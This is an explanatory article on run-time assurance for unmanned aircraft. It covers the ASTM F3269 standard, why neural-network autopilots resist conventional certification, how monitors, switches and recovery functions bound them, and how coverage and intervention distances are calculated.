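# Safely bounding complex flight functions in unmanned aircraft, and the limits of the method for learned components

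## Why do some flight functions need to be bounded instead of certified directly?

Run-time assurance is a method of keeping an aircraft safe while it relies on a function that nobody has shown to be reliable. A trusted monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour in flight, and if the untrusted function is steering towards danger, the monitor hands control to a trusted backup. Engineers have developed the method largely for unmanned aircraft, whose makers want to use neural-network autopilots, components from the car industry and other parts that fit badly into aviation's normal approval process. The unmanned aircraft committee of ASTM International, a standards organisation, wrote the industry standard for the method, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269.

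### How aircraft functions earn approval

To get an aircraft approved, the manufacturer first works out what would happen to the aircraft and to people if each function stopped or misbehaved, and places each such failure condition in one of five classes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a maximum probability for every class that affects safety, with lower limits for worse outcomes. The effects and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large transport airplanes. The class also determines the development assurance level, a grade from A to E for the rigour of the development work. The last column gives the number of objectives a developer must meet at each level under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

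| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
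| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E | 0 |

A small drone carries no people, so its designers consider the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and the airliner figures do not transfer directly. The rigour required still depends on the harm a failure could cause. ASTM refers designers to safety assessment guidance that suits the operation, including a separate practice for small unmanned aircraft.

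Engineers can estimate the failure probability of a pump or a length of wire from service records. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of mistakes in the requirements, design or code that are present from the first flight. Measuring how often these mistakes cause failures is impractical for the strictest limits in the table. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n* per hour, so demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

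The FAA notes that engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. For integrated systems that perform complex functions, they may be unable to determine all the possible states or run all the tests needed, so the FAA accepts evidence about how the developers worked. This approach, called development assurance, is a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation, and it is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. ASTM calls this traditional approach design-time assurance because engineers must show that the function will behave as required before it enters service.

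ARP4754 describes the process for whole aircraft and their systems, DO-254 for electronic hardware, and DO-178C for software. Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do, break this into finer requirements, and link each requirement in both directions to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can use these links to find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement explains. Such code might do something unintended in flight. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives need a check by someone other than the author of the item. The FAA accepts these standards as one way to show that a design meets the rules, and it will consider alternatives that an applicant proposes. A method like run-time assurance has to be proposed as one of these alternatives.

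### What a neural network cannot supply

A learned component is a function whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An imaginary example is a small neural network that steers a drone along a power line. It receives four numbers (distance from the line, heading error, speed and crosswind) and returns a bank angle. It has two layers of 64 units between input and output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results with a fixed offset, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network has 4,545 weights and offsets in total. A training program, not a person, set their values by adjusting them over many simulated flights until the drone stayed close to the line.

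The developer can write a top-level requirement, such as that the drone must stay within five metres of the line, but the problem arises with more detailed requirements. In hand-written software, a requirement such as "never bank more than 20 degrees above a speed of 10 metres per second" leads to particular lines of code, and a reviewer can compare the two. The network's code is a few lines of multiplication and addition, and it could be the same in a network that parks cars. The weights determine how the drone steers, and no requirement explains why weight number 2,017 is 0.31 and not 0.29. DO-178C also requires developers to verify data files that alter a program's behaviour, but they can't verify a weight unless someone can state what its value should be.

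Test coverage fails differently, because full coverage is too easy to reach. Developers of ordinary software record which parts of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch may hide an error. But one short flight runs every line of the network's code, so coverage reaches 100% when the reviewer has learned almost nothing about the steering.

Untested inputs remain a problem. With hand-written rules, a tester can generalise from one case to similar ones, because the same line of code handles every speed above the limit. In the network, different units switch on and off as the inputs change, and no document identifies the regions of inputs where one test can represent many. The developer cannot test every input either. A thousand values for each of the four inputs make 10¹² combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at a thousand a second, and the points between those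 values would still be untested. A network that takes camera images has many thousands of inputs instead of four.

ASTM's committee named much the same gaps when it first wrote the standard. It listed requirements, the elimination of unintended functionality, traceability and coverage, and test cases as hard to produce for such functions. The original wording appears in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions.

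A neural network is hard to certify directly because it lacks the written chain of reasons that, in a certified autopilot, links each intended behaviour to the code. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, write that current verification demands exhaustive offline testing of every possible state, which is impossible for adaptive software. This overstates what certification delivers. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, point out that nobody tests certified software exhaustively either, and that it is not free of defects. They use the point to defend flying uncertified software behind a monitor. The defence is only partial, because imperfect evidence about one system does not justify having less about another, and the monitor has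 to make up the difference.

Mathematical proof could in principle replace the missing chain. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, mention notable efforts to build and verify provably safe neural controllers, but judge that these systems are often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees.

### What counts as a complex function

ASTM calls the function inside the bound the complex function, a slightly misleading name because the function no longer has to be complex. In the first edition, the term meant software whose effect on the aircraft is difficult to predict because of factors such as machine learning, fuzzy logic or gusts of wind. The second edition bases the definition on the evidence about the function instead of its behavior. A complex function is now the unassured function for which a designer is using run-time assurance,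 and it may be any function, algorithm, component or system that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance practices.

The FAA, unlike ASTM, calls a system complex if people cannot easily understand its operation or its failures without analytical methods. An airliner's certified flight-control software is complex by the FAA's definition but not by ASTM's, while a simple sensor from a car-parts supplier may be complex only by ASTM's.

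Commercial parts are one of ASTM's main concerns. The standard's examples include automotive components with mature software and a long service history, whose developers never followed aviation's process, and industrial products whose source code is unavailable. Such a part may work very well, but the applicant cannot prove it in the required form. Learned components fall under the same definition. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, equates the "complex function" of the standard's first edition with a learning-enabled component.

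The definition also covers people. One of the standard's worked examples is a ground collision avoidance system, which takes control when an aircraft is about to hit terrain and gives it back once the flight path is clear. US Air Force F-16s carry one. If the aircraft has a pilot, the pilot is the unassured function. ASTM acknowledges in a footnote that a licence is a form of pedigree but does not fully cover the ways human performance can fail. On rare occasions, a pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

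So the category includes a conventional part with no paperwork, a licensed human and a network with thousands of unexplained weights. These share little beyond a lack of accepted evidence, so a good record in bounding one of them is weak evidence that bounding will work for another.

### From Simplex to the ASTM standard

With run-time assurance, engineers show that a complex function's mistakes cannot take the aircraft past a limit, rather than showing that the function is right. They define the limits, such as a minimum height or a boundary on the map, and build a monitor and a backup controller that are simple enough to certify in the normal way. The complex function flies the aircraft while it is well inside the limits, and the monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the aircraft inside them. The safety evidence then concerns the monitor, the switch and the backup.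 Hobbs and colleagues observe that this work does not become harder as the complex function grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that function. They add that designers should still have some confidence in the function itself.

The idea of bounding a complex function predates the current interest in machine learning. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described a way to introduce new control software into a running system. Their trial on a chip-manufacturing process that deposits thin films from a plasma was one of the early demonstrations. Off-the-shelf parts were already part of the motive. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi explained in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* that these parts keep a system affordable, but that some will inevitably contain bugs and the vendor decides when to upgrade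 them.

The approach's motto, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", is the title of a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the approach with an example in which engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever the fast program does internally.

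Flight control is harder to check than sorting, where a complete check of the answer takes little computation. Many flight functions have no such check, and there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking only the state that a command would lead to. The system may execute the command if that state lies within the region that the simple controller can stabilise, and must reject it otherwise. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the well-understood control laws of the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle. This method requires engineers to be able to measure the aircraft's state and work out the region that the simple controller can stabilise.

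The name "run-time assurance" came from the aerospace industry. In a 2013 US Air Force study, Clark and colleagues credit Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin with originating the concept around 2002. They examined the calculation of safe boundaries, monitoring, timing and model-based design, and concluded that there was not yet a common framework for autonomous vehicles. In 2015, John Schierman of Barron Associates and colleagues produced a second study, from a programme funded by the Air Force. They extended Simplex from a single backup to several, considered monitors at every layer from inner-loop control to fleet mission planning, and drafted a safety argument for certification. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper from inside the group that revised the standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues regard the 2015 study as the seminal work for adaptive flight control.

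The cost of certification may be contributing to deaths in light aircraft. Loss of control accounted for more than 40% of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and in 2016 Hook and colleagues, including members from NASA, the FAA and the Air Force, argued that even a simple autopilot could prevent many of these. Yet installing a basic certified one in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and in some cases the autopilot was worth more than the aircraft. They proposed using a cheap uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor that would disconnect it and return control to the pilot if it failed. The human is the trusted backup here, rather than the untrusted function as in the collision avoidance example. Hook and colleagues recognized that the pilot must therefore be able to recover the aircraft when the autopilot fails, or there must be another way out, such as a parachute.

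ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017, for the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. It approved the second in July 2021, published it that November, and removed "flight" and "unmanned" from the title. The new scope may extend to aspects of crewed aircraft and to ground systems, and it allows a human to be either the complex function or the backup. ASTM's committee hoped the practice would provide a way to accept functions that traditional methods had excluded. It also noted that no accepted formal guidance then existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft that contain such functions.

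## What does the ASTM standard require?

F3269 sets out the parts of a run-time assurance system and what each part must do, but leaves almost every number to the designer. According to ASTM, the designer complies by using the standard to write requirements for a particular system, adding them to the specification of the larger system (the aircraft, or the part of it that the bound protects), and then verifying and validating them there. The limits and reaction times that an authority can check are therefore in the aircraft's specification and differ between designs.

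ASTM uses "shall" for what a designer must do to comply, "should" for recommended practice and "may" for options. Of the standard's 32 numbered requirements, 31 use "shall". The other uses "should", so a designer can comply without meeting it. It recommends that a recovery function signal the monitor when the function cannot produce an output.

The standard's 31 "shall" clauses contain no performance figures or test methods, although ASTM states that such clauses carry enough detail to define compliance, for example threshold values or test methods. Part of the reason, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, is that the group revising the standard had to make its requirements performance-based, so that designers could meet them with different architectures. With this freedom, two compliant designs can differ widely in how well they protect people.

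### The path of one command

Suppose the power-line drone is a small winged aircraft flying at 15 metres per second. Its designer has set a bank limit of 20 degrees at that speed, and the neural network now commands a bank of 35 degrees towards the line. The network is the complex function, and the designer must build four kinds of assured component around it: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. ASTM lets designers spread these across hardware and software as they like, but requires all four.

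All of these components must meet the development assurance level in the larger system's specification. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this is the level the complex function's job would require, so a steering function that requires level A needs level A components around it. ASTM only recommends the safety assessment that produces this level, though it is hard to see how a designer could justify a level without one.

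The input manager prepares data for the other components. It must condition all untrusted data by dropping invalid values, forcing them into range or marking them as out of range. It must then check all data, including trusted data, for dynamic consistency, which ASTM defines as using a known model of behaviour to compare quantities measured by separate sensors. For example, a drone banked at 20 degrees and flying at 15 metres per second should turn by about 14 degrees a second. If the compass heading stays constant while the gyroscopes indicate that bank, either the compass or the gyroscopes are wrong.

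In ASTM's own example of an input check, a compass reading stored as a 32-bit number can take values far outside 0 to 360 degrees, and the input manager should mark those values as invalid. This check is weak because it only tests the range of a single sensor, so a compass stuck at 90 degrees would pass. The weakness matters because the monitor and the recovery functions treat the input manager's outputs as assured data, even if the data came from untrusted sensors. ASTM suggests voting between redundant sensors, or fusing several poor ones into a better estimate, but gives no test for when such checks are enough. The input manager must at least report the quality of its outputs, such as their update rate, accuracy, precision and latency.

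The safety monitor determines whether the network may stay in control. ASTM requires it to evaluate behaviour continuously and to detect signs that the larger system will leave its safe state. It may check the complex function's output, the switch's output, the larger system's behaviour, or any combination of these. Nagarajan and colleagues reduce these options to two main variants, which check either the function directly or the larger system.

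A monitor that checks the function's output compares the 35-degree command with the 20-degree limit and rejects it, perhaps before the drone has begun to roll. The designer needs a rule that tells bad commands from good ones, and a rule for single commands can miss a bad series. For example, a run of 10-degree banks, all within the limit, can still carry the drone into the line. A monitor that checks the aircraft's motion tracks only the drone's distance from the line and its speed towards it. It works without information about the network and can catch any mistake that moves the drone the wrong way, but it reacts later, so the designer must leave more room for the recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues mention flight time, height, speed and area of operation as limits that a designer can enforce in this way.

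The command goes straight from the network to the switch. If the monitor watches the function, a copy also goes through the input manager, which checks it without changing how the function behaves. The group revising the standard was still debating this routing when Nagarajan and colleagues wrote their paper, and the published edition settled it. With this routing, the switch may pass on the 35-degree command a fraction of a second before the monitor rejects it. The designer must count that delay, because ASTM requires a figure for all timing from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

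The switch is the simplest component. It must accept commands only from the monitor, pass on only the output of the source the monitor has selected, and have exactly one source at all times. The designer must also prevent harmful jolts when the source changes. If the network has just commanded 35 degrees to the right and the backup commands 15 degrees to the left, an abrupt change could upset a light aircraft.

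The recovery function, here a simple autopilot that steers back to the planned track, takes over when the monitor selects it. It must use only assured data, have its output ready at the moment of selection, and keep the output of the switch within the predefined bounds. The last requirement is the most demanding in the standard because it applies whatever the network did beforehand. ASTM recommends, but does not require, a design that returns the system to a state where the complex function can resume, so designers may still use a parachute, which cannot do that.

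| Part | What the designer or part shall do | What the designer or part should do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Reach the specified assurance level; quantify timing; operate only within coverage; detect and handle component failures | Carry out a safety assessment; avoid using the bound to excuse a poor complex function |
| Input manager | Condition untrusted data; check all data for consistency; report data quality | No separate recommendation |
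| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will lead out of the safe state; select exactly one source | Keep false alarms acceptably rare; avoid frequent switching back and forth |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor; pass on exactly one source | No separate recommendation |
| Recovery function | Use only assured data; be ready when selected; stay within the predefined bounds | Warn the monitor when it has no output; return the system to normal operation |

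### From normal flight to failure

The designer must set predefined bounds and a trigger threshold inside them. Suppose the drone must never be more than five metres from the line, and the monitor intervenes at three metres. Up to three metres, the system is in what ASTM calls the nominal region. Between three and five metres, it is in the recovery region, where a recovery function has control. Beyond five metres, the run-time assurance system has failed, even if nothing is damaged.

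ASTM describes four scenarios, all of which begin in the nominal region with the complex function in control:

- Scenario a: The drone drifts to two metres and comes back. It never crosses the threshold, and the network keeps control throughout.
- Scenario b: The drone reaches three metres, and the monitor selects the recovery function, which steers it back. Once the network's own commands are acceptable again, the monitor returns control to it.
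- Scenario c: The drone crosses the threshold and the recovery function takes over, but it cannot bring the drone back inside three metres, or the network keeps asking for unacceptable manoeuvres. The recovery function stays in control and holds the drone safely within five metres.
- Scenario d: The recovery function takes over but cannot hold the drone within the bounds. The drone passes five metres and the system has failed.

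Scenario c counts as a success for safety, although the inspection flight may be over. A compliant design should never reach scenario d, because the recovery function has to keep the output within the bounds. However, ASTM notes that the system can cross the threshold and fail in the same time step. If a gust moves the drone from 2.9 to 5.1 metres between two readings, the system fails before any recovery starts. ASTM therefore recommends estimating, even during normal flight, whether and when the system may leave the nominal region, and using the estimate to set margins.

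Either limit may be fixed or change during the flight. In strong wind, for example, a designer might reduce the trigger threshold from three metres to two so the monitor intervenes earlier. The system must continually recompute a changing limit, and ASTM warns that the result may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

ASTM defines a safe state as one in which the larger system is within acceptable limits, and the predefined bounds as the acceptable limits that keep it in a safe state. These definitions are circular, so the designer has to supply the actual limits. There is no protection against a hazard that no bound covers. If the only bound were on its distance from the line, for example, the drone could hold its track perfectly and still hit a crane beside the line.

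### Where the system may operate

A monitor and a recovery function each work only in certain conditions. A camera-based monitor may fail in fog, and a parachute needs time to open. ASTM calls the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work the "coverage" of the run-time assurance system, and requires the designer to determine them.

The designer first lists every operating point at which the larger system is expected to fly. A point is a combination of values, such as a height and a wind speed. For each recovery function, the designer finds the set of points at which evidence from before flight shows that it can keep the system safe or restore what the complex function was doing. For each monitor, the designer finds the set of points at which such evidence shows that it can detect misbehaviour. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets for the recovery functions, and M₁, M₂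 and so on are the sets for the monitors, the coverage C is

C = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The union (∪) of several sets contains every point that is in at least one of them, and the intersection (∩) of two sets contains only the points in both. A point belongs to the coverage if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work there.

Take an imaginary delivery drone that its maker wants to fly at heights up to 120 metres in winds up to 12 metres per second. It has these four protections:

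- a parachute, which works from 40 metres upwards in any of these winds (R₁)
- a controlled landing, which works from any height in winds up to 6 metres per second (R₂)
- a monitor that uses satellite positioning, which is reliable from 30 metres upwards, clear of trees and buildings (M₁)
- a monitor that uses a laser to measure height above the ground, which works up to 20 metres (M₂)

| Height | Working monitor | Recovery in wind up to 6 m/s | Recovery in wind of 6 to 12 m/s | Flight allowed |
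|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 m | Laser | Landing | None | Only in wind up to 6 m/s |
| Between 20 and 30 m | None | Landing | None | Never |
| 30 m to just under 40 m | Satellite | Landing | None | Only in wind up to 6 m/s |
| 40 to 120 m | Satellite | Parachute or landing | Parachute | In all planned winds |

If height and wind form the two sides of a rectangle, the coverage fills 79% of it. The design is more limited than that figure suggests, because the band between 20 and 30 metres has no monitor and splits the coverage in two. The drone cannot legitimately climb from one part to the other under the complex function. In winds above 6 metres per second, it cannot take off. ASTM notes that coverage can consist of disconnected sets, and this example shows why a designer has to consider the shape of the coverage as well as its size.

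Nagarajan and colleagues say a designer can deal with a gap by developing a new monitor or recovery function, or by forbidding operation there. A laser that works up to 30 metres would join the two pieces in light wind. For take-off in strong wind, the designer would need a backup that works near the ground, or could let a conventionally certified function fly the first 40 metres.

The coverage limit also applies during flight. Suppose the drone is at 35 metres in a wind of 5 metres per second, and the wind rises to 8. The drone has not moved, but the landing function is no longer dependable and the drone is too low for the parachute. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage, but does not explain how. One way would be to treat the edge of the coverage as another bound and start the landing when the wind reaches, say, 5.5 metres per second.

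### Faults and delays that the formula misses

The formula checks, one point at a time, whether any monitor and any recovery function work there. It does not check whether the monitor can detect the particular fault, or whether the recovery function can deal with it. The laser monitor, for example, can detect that the drone is sinking too fast, but not that it is leaving its approved area. At 15 metres in light wind, the formula therefore counts the drone as covered even while it flies sideways out of that area.

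Recovery functions have the same problem. Suppose the drone is at a height of 60 metres in a wind of 10 metres per second when the satellite monitor detects that it is heading for the downwind edge of its area, 80 metres away. The parachute is the only backup for that wind. If the drone sinks at 5 metres per second under the parachute, it takes 12 seconds to land and drifts 120 metres, so the recovery itself carries it over the edge. A careful designer could add distance from the edge as a third variable and exclude such points from the parachute's set. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the designer expresses the intended scope in whatever dimensions seem appropriate, so the result depends on which variables the designer chooses.

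A stricter calculation, which ASTM does not ask for, would repeat the formula for each kind of misbehaviour, counting only the monitors that can detect that kind and the recovery functions that can correct it. It would keep only the points that pass for every kind. If the delivery drone must guard against leaving its area, this method would rule out all flight below 30 metres, because the only monitor there is the laser, which cannot detect that the drone has left its area.

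Delay causes another kind of error. The formula counts a fault that begins at 42 metres as covered, because the drone is then two metres above the parachute's minimum height. But if the complex function sends the drone into a dive at 8 metres per second, and detection, switching and firing take half a second, the parachute starts to open at 38 metres, two metres below the minimum.

Other clauses deal with these errors. ASTM requires the monitor to select a suitable recovery function, and it counts a recovery function as available only if it is both operational and applicable. The parachute in the downwind example is not applicable. The designer must quantify the whole chain of delays, which may include the time to notice the crossing, choose a recovery function, start it, switch to it and complete the manoeuvre. The designer must also set the trigger threshold so that the selected recovery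 keeps the system within its bounds. The standard separately recommends safety margins. Together, the clauses rule out both errors, but a coverage map alone does not show that a designer has avoided them. The map meets only one of the 31 requirements, and an authority would also need to see the timing analysis and the match between faults and recoveries.

### When monitors disagree

Designers can give the safety monitor several subfunctions, either to widen its coverage or to reach the required assurance by using different methods and sensors. The subfunctions may recommend different actions. Suppose the delivery drone also has a monitor for other aircraft. The satellite monitor recommends landing because the drone is near its boundary, while the traffic monitor detects a helicopter below and recommends staying airborne.

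For such cases, ASTM requires the safety monitor to include an arbitrator that weighs every recommendation and selects one recovery function. The designer must also have a scheme for prioritizing the available recovery functions. ASTM suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome, but only as an example. The monitor must also be able to switch between recovery functions, so the drone could hold its height until the helicopter has passed and then land.

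This part of the standard draws partly on NASA's work. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe how NASA and the University of Tulsa extended the first edition's design for a highly autonomous aircraft. Hook and Skoog argue for several simple monitors, divided by piloting task, rather than a single monitor for everything, because simple monitors are easier to verify and more robust together. Each monitor reports a manoeuvre and the consequence at stake. A component called the moral compass then selects the report with the most serious consequence, following rules about when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft.

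NASA's rule ranks the dangers, while ASTM's example ranks the results of the responses, so they can lead to different choices. A collision with a helicopter is worse than crossing a boundary, so the traffic monitor takes priority under NASA's rule. Following ASTM's example would also mean considering what the drone might hit if it stayed up and drifted out of its area. This requires more information, and estimating the risk of every response in flight is harder than ranking dangers in advance. The standard does not prescribe any arbitration logic, and Nagarajan and colleagues say arbitration needs further research.

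ASTM also allows several complete run-time assurance systems on one aircraft, as long as they do not compete to output the same data. For example, a designer might bound navigation and engine control separately. Nagarajan and colleagues add that a designer can split a function into parts and bound both the individual parts and the whole.

### What the standard leaves to others

The standard's largest omission is how to build a monitor. ASTM specifies what a monitor must detect, but gives no algorithm, prediction method or acceptable rate of missed faults. It recommends that the false alarm rate be acceptable, but leaves the figure to the larger system's specification. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the group concentrated on higher-level requirements and treated the implementation of the monitor, switch and recovery function as outside its task. They report that the group also left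 out requirements on the availability of recovery functions because it considered them too prescriptive. The published text does define availability, however, and recommends that a recovery function report when it has no output.

The standard also does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which ASTM tells designers to consider separately during development. Integration matters because a monitor that shares a processor or power supply with the complex function can fail along with it. ASTM recommends partitioning and modularity, and requires designers to detect and handle component failures, but it does not require separate hardware.

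The bound ASTM describes holds only inside the coverage, and the standard gives no guidance for a drone operating outside that coverage. ASTM also acknowledges that the architecture will not fit every use and that some applications may need additional components.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) identifies another gap, for drones that fly as a group. F3269 provides for a switch to a backup, but not for telling the other drones the reason, even though they may need to replan. The paper proposes that each monitor also send data about its drone's health to the group. Because the extra hardware is heavy, the design targets drones above 10 kilograms. The paper describes the standard's response to a fault as ending the flight or loitering, but ASTM also allows the complex function to resume. The criticism about the missing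 reason is fair, since none of the standard's interfaces carries it, and a remote pilot might want to know it too.

### The 2017 and 2021 editions

The second edition is more than twice as long as the first, and ASTM's marked-up comparison shows that it is closer to a rewrite than an update.

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 pages | 21 pages |
| Word for trusted parts | Pedigreed | Assured |
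| Outer and inner limits | Pre-defined limits and recovery trigger thresholds | Predefined bounds and safety monitor trigger threshold |
| What the monitor watches | The state of the aircraft | The aircraft, the complex function's output, or both |
| Coverage | Not a defined term | A formula, and a duty to stay within the result |
| Timing | A named delay for each stage, with a diagram | One requirement to quantify all delays, with an example in an appendix |

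The most important change for designers is in what the monitor tracks. In the first edition, it tracked only the aircraft's state relative to hazards. Under the second, a designer can bound a function whose mistakes do not immediately show in the flight path. Nagarajan and colleagues mention sensor fusion and actuation as possible uses, and note that the larger system could be an aircraft's propulsion rather than the whole aircraft.

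The second edition adds coverage, which gives designers a defined way to show where protection exists. The first edition had no such method, though it recommended considering the aircraft's state and the recovery times when ranking several backups. The timing clauses, however, became less specific. The first edition broke the delay into the time to process sensor data, to decide, for the backup to begin acting and for it to finish. The second edition asks for the same information but leaves the breakdown to the designer.

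The 2021 requirements and best practices also omit two useful pieces of advice from the first edition. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) recommended keeping the recovery function's commands as simple as practicable, and advised that repeated recoveries during one mission may be a sign that the complex function is not performing properly. Designers still have a strong incentive to keep the recovery function simple, because they must assure it. The advice on repeated recoveries is harder to replace. The second edition recommends limiting false alarms and rapid switching, but a complex function that needs a genuine recovery on every flight violates neither recommendation. ASTM does now warn against using run-time assurance as a substitute for good design, which addresses a similar concern but doesn't give operators a sign to look for.

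Hook and Skoog trace the first edition to NASA's work on collision avoidance, and say that ASTM formed its working group to capture NASA's architecture. The second edition adopted several monitors and the dynamic consistency checks that also appear in NASA's extended design. It left out NASA's second switch, which was meant to keep the monitors useful in an emergency when data quality degrades.

F3269-21 remains the current edition. ASTM (2026) listed it in the May 2026 contents of the volume that holds its unmanned aircraft standards. There is no public sign of a revision, although the committee may have one in draft. A review is due, because the committee approved F3269-21 in July 2021 and ASTM, in a notice about another aviation standard, refers to a requirement to renew standards every five years.

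The same subcommittee has been more active with a related standard on drone software. ASTM published *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) in August, and it lists the FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight among its intended uses. It relies on testing and consistent development processes instead of DO-178C's strict tracing of requirements. That approach might suit the trusted parts of a small drone. The first edition of F3269 cited an earlier version of this standard, but the second edition removed the citation and gives DO-178C, DO-254 and ARP4754A as its examples of accepted practice.

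## How is the point of intervention calculated?

ASTM requires a trigger threshold that leaves the recovery function enough room to finish inside the predefined bounds, but gives no formula for it. For a drone that can stop in mid-air, the calculation is the same as for a car's stopping distance.

Suppose a multirotor drone is flying at 20 metres per second (m/s) straight towards a geofence, a boundary on the map that it must not cross. The recovery function stops the drone by tilting it backwards, which takes 4 m/s off its speed every second (4 m/s²). Half a second passes between the drone reaching the threshold and the start of the braking. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking, the drone needs

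distance = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The monitor must therefore intervene at least 60 metres from the fence, before any allowance for wind or position error.

| Speed | Braking alone | With 0.5 s delay | With 1 s delay | With 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 17.5 m | 22.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 60 m | 70 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 112.5 m | 127.5 m | 142.5 m | 172.5 m |

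Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a drone flying at 10 m/s needs less than a third of the room to stop that it needs at 20 m/s. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simpler rule as its baseline: the backup takes over at a fixed distance from the fence, whatever the speed. If that distance were 60 metres, the backup would interrupt a drone drifting at 2 m/s, which needs only 1.5 metres to stop, and would act far too late for one flying at 30 m/s.

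A single component may cause most of the delay. In *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026), the total delay was 1,033 milliseconds, of which about 1,000 came from a satellite positioning unit that updated once a second. A drone at 20 m/s covers almost 21 metres during the total delay. A unit that updated ten times a second could shorten that distance by about 18 metres, while a faster processor would hardly change it.

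The designer has to use the longest possible delay, because the average does not bound the worst case. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same stopping formula to an air taxi. The delay in the taxi's mission software can vary widely, so the design puts the safety functions in a separate layer with hard deadlines, so their delay has a known maximum.

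The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, although the complex function still controls the drone then. If the drone accelerates towards the fence at 4 m/s² for that half second, it covers 10.5 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs another 60.5 metres to brake, which makes 71 metres in total. A designer who does not trust the complex function should use 71 metres or limit the drone's acceleration near the fence.

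### Margins for position, wind and the aircraft itself

European drone rules use a similar calculation. An operator defines the area where the drone is meant to fly and surrounds it with a contingency volume, in which the drone must carry out a recovery. The edge of the inner area roughly corresponds to ASTM's trigger threshold, and the outer edge of the contingency volume to the predefined bound. The *Glossary* of dipul, the German government's drone platform, gives the width of the contingency volume as the sum of the satellite positioning error, the position-holding error, the map error, the distance flown before a reaction, the manoeuvre distance and any extra the operator chooses. The Finnish authority Traficom similarly tells applicants to consider navigation accuracy, errors in following the path and errors in the path itself.

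For the 20 m/s drone, allowing 3 metres for positioning error, 3 metres for position-holding error and 1 metre for map error would raise the total from 60 to 67 metres. Wind can add more distance than these errors. If a tailwind cuts the available braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the braking distance rises from 50 to about 67 metres, and the total to 84. Adding the three position errors in full is cautious, because they rarely all reach their maximum together. Combining them statistically, as the square root of the sum of their squares, would save less than 3 metres, so the designer has more to gain from measuring how well the drone brakes in wind.

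The drone's deceleration depends on how far it can tilt. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows guidance from Germany's aviation authority, calculates deceleration as g × tan φ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the tilt angle. A tilt of about 22 degrees gives the 4 m/s² in the example. At 30 degrees, the braking distance from 20 m/s falls to 35 metres.

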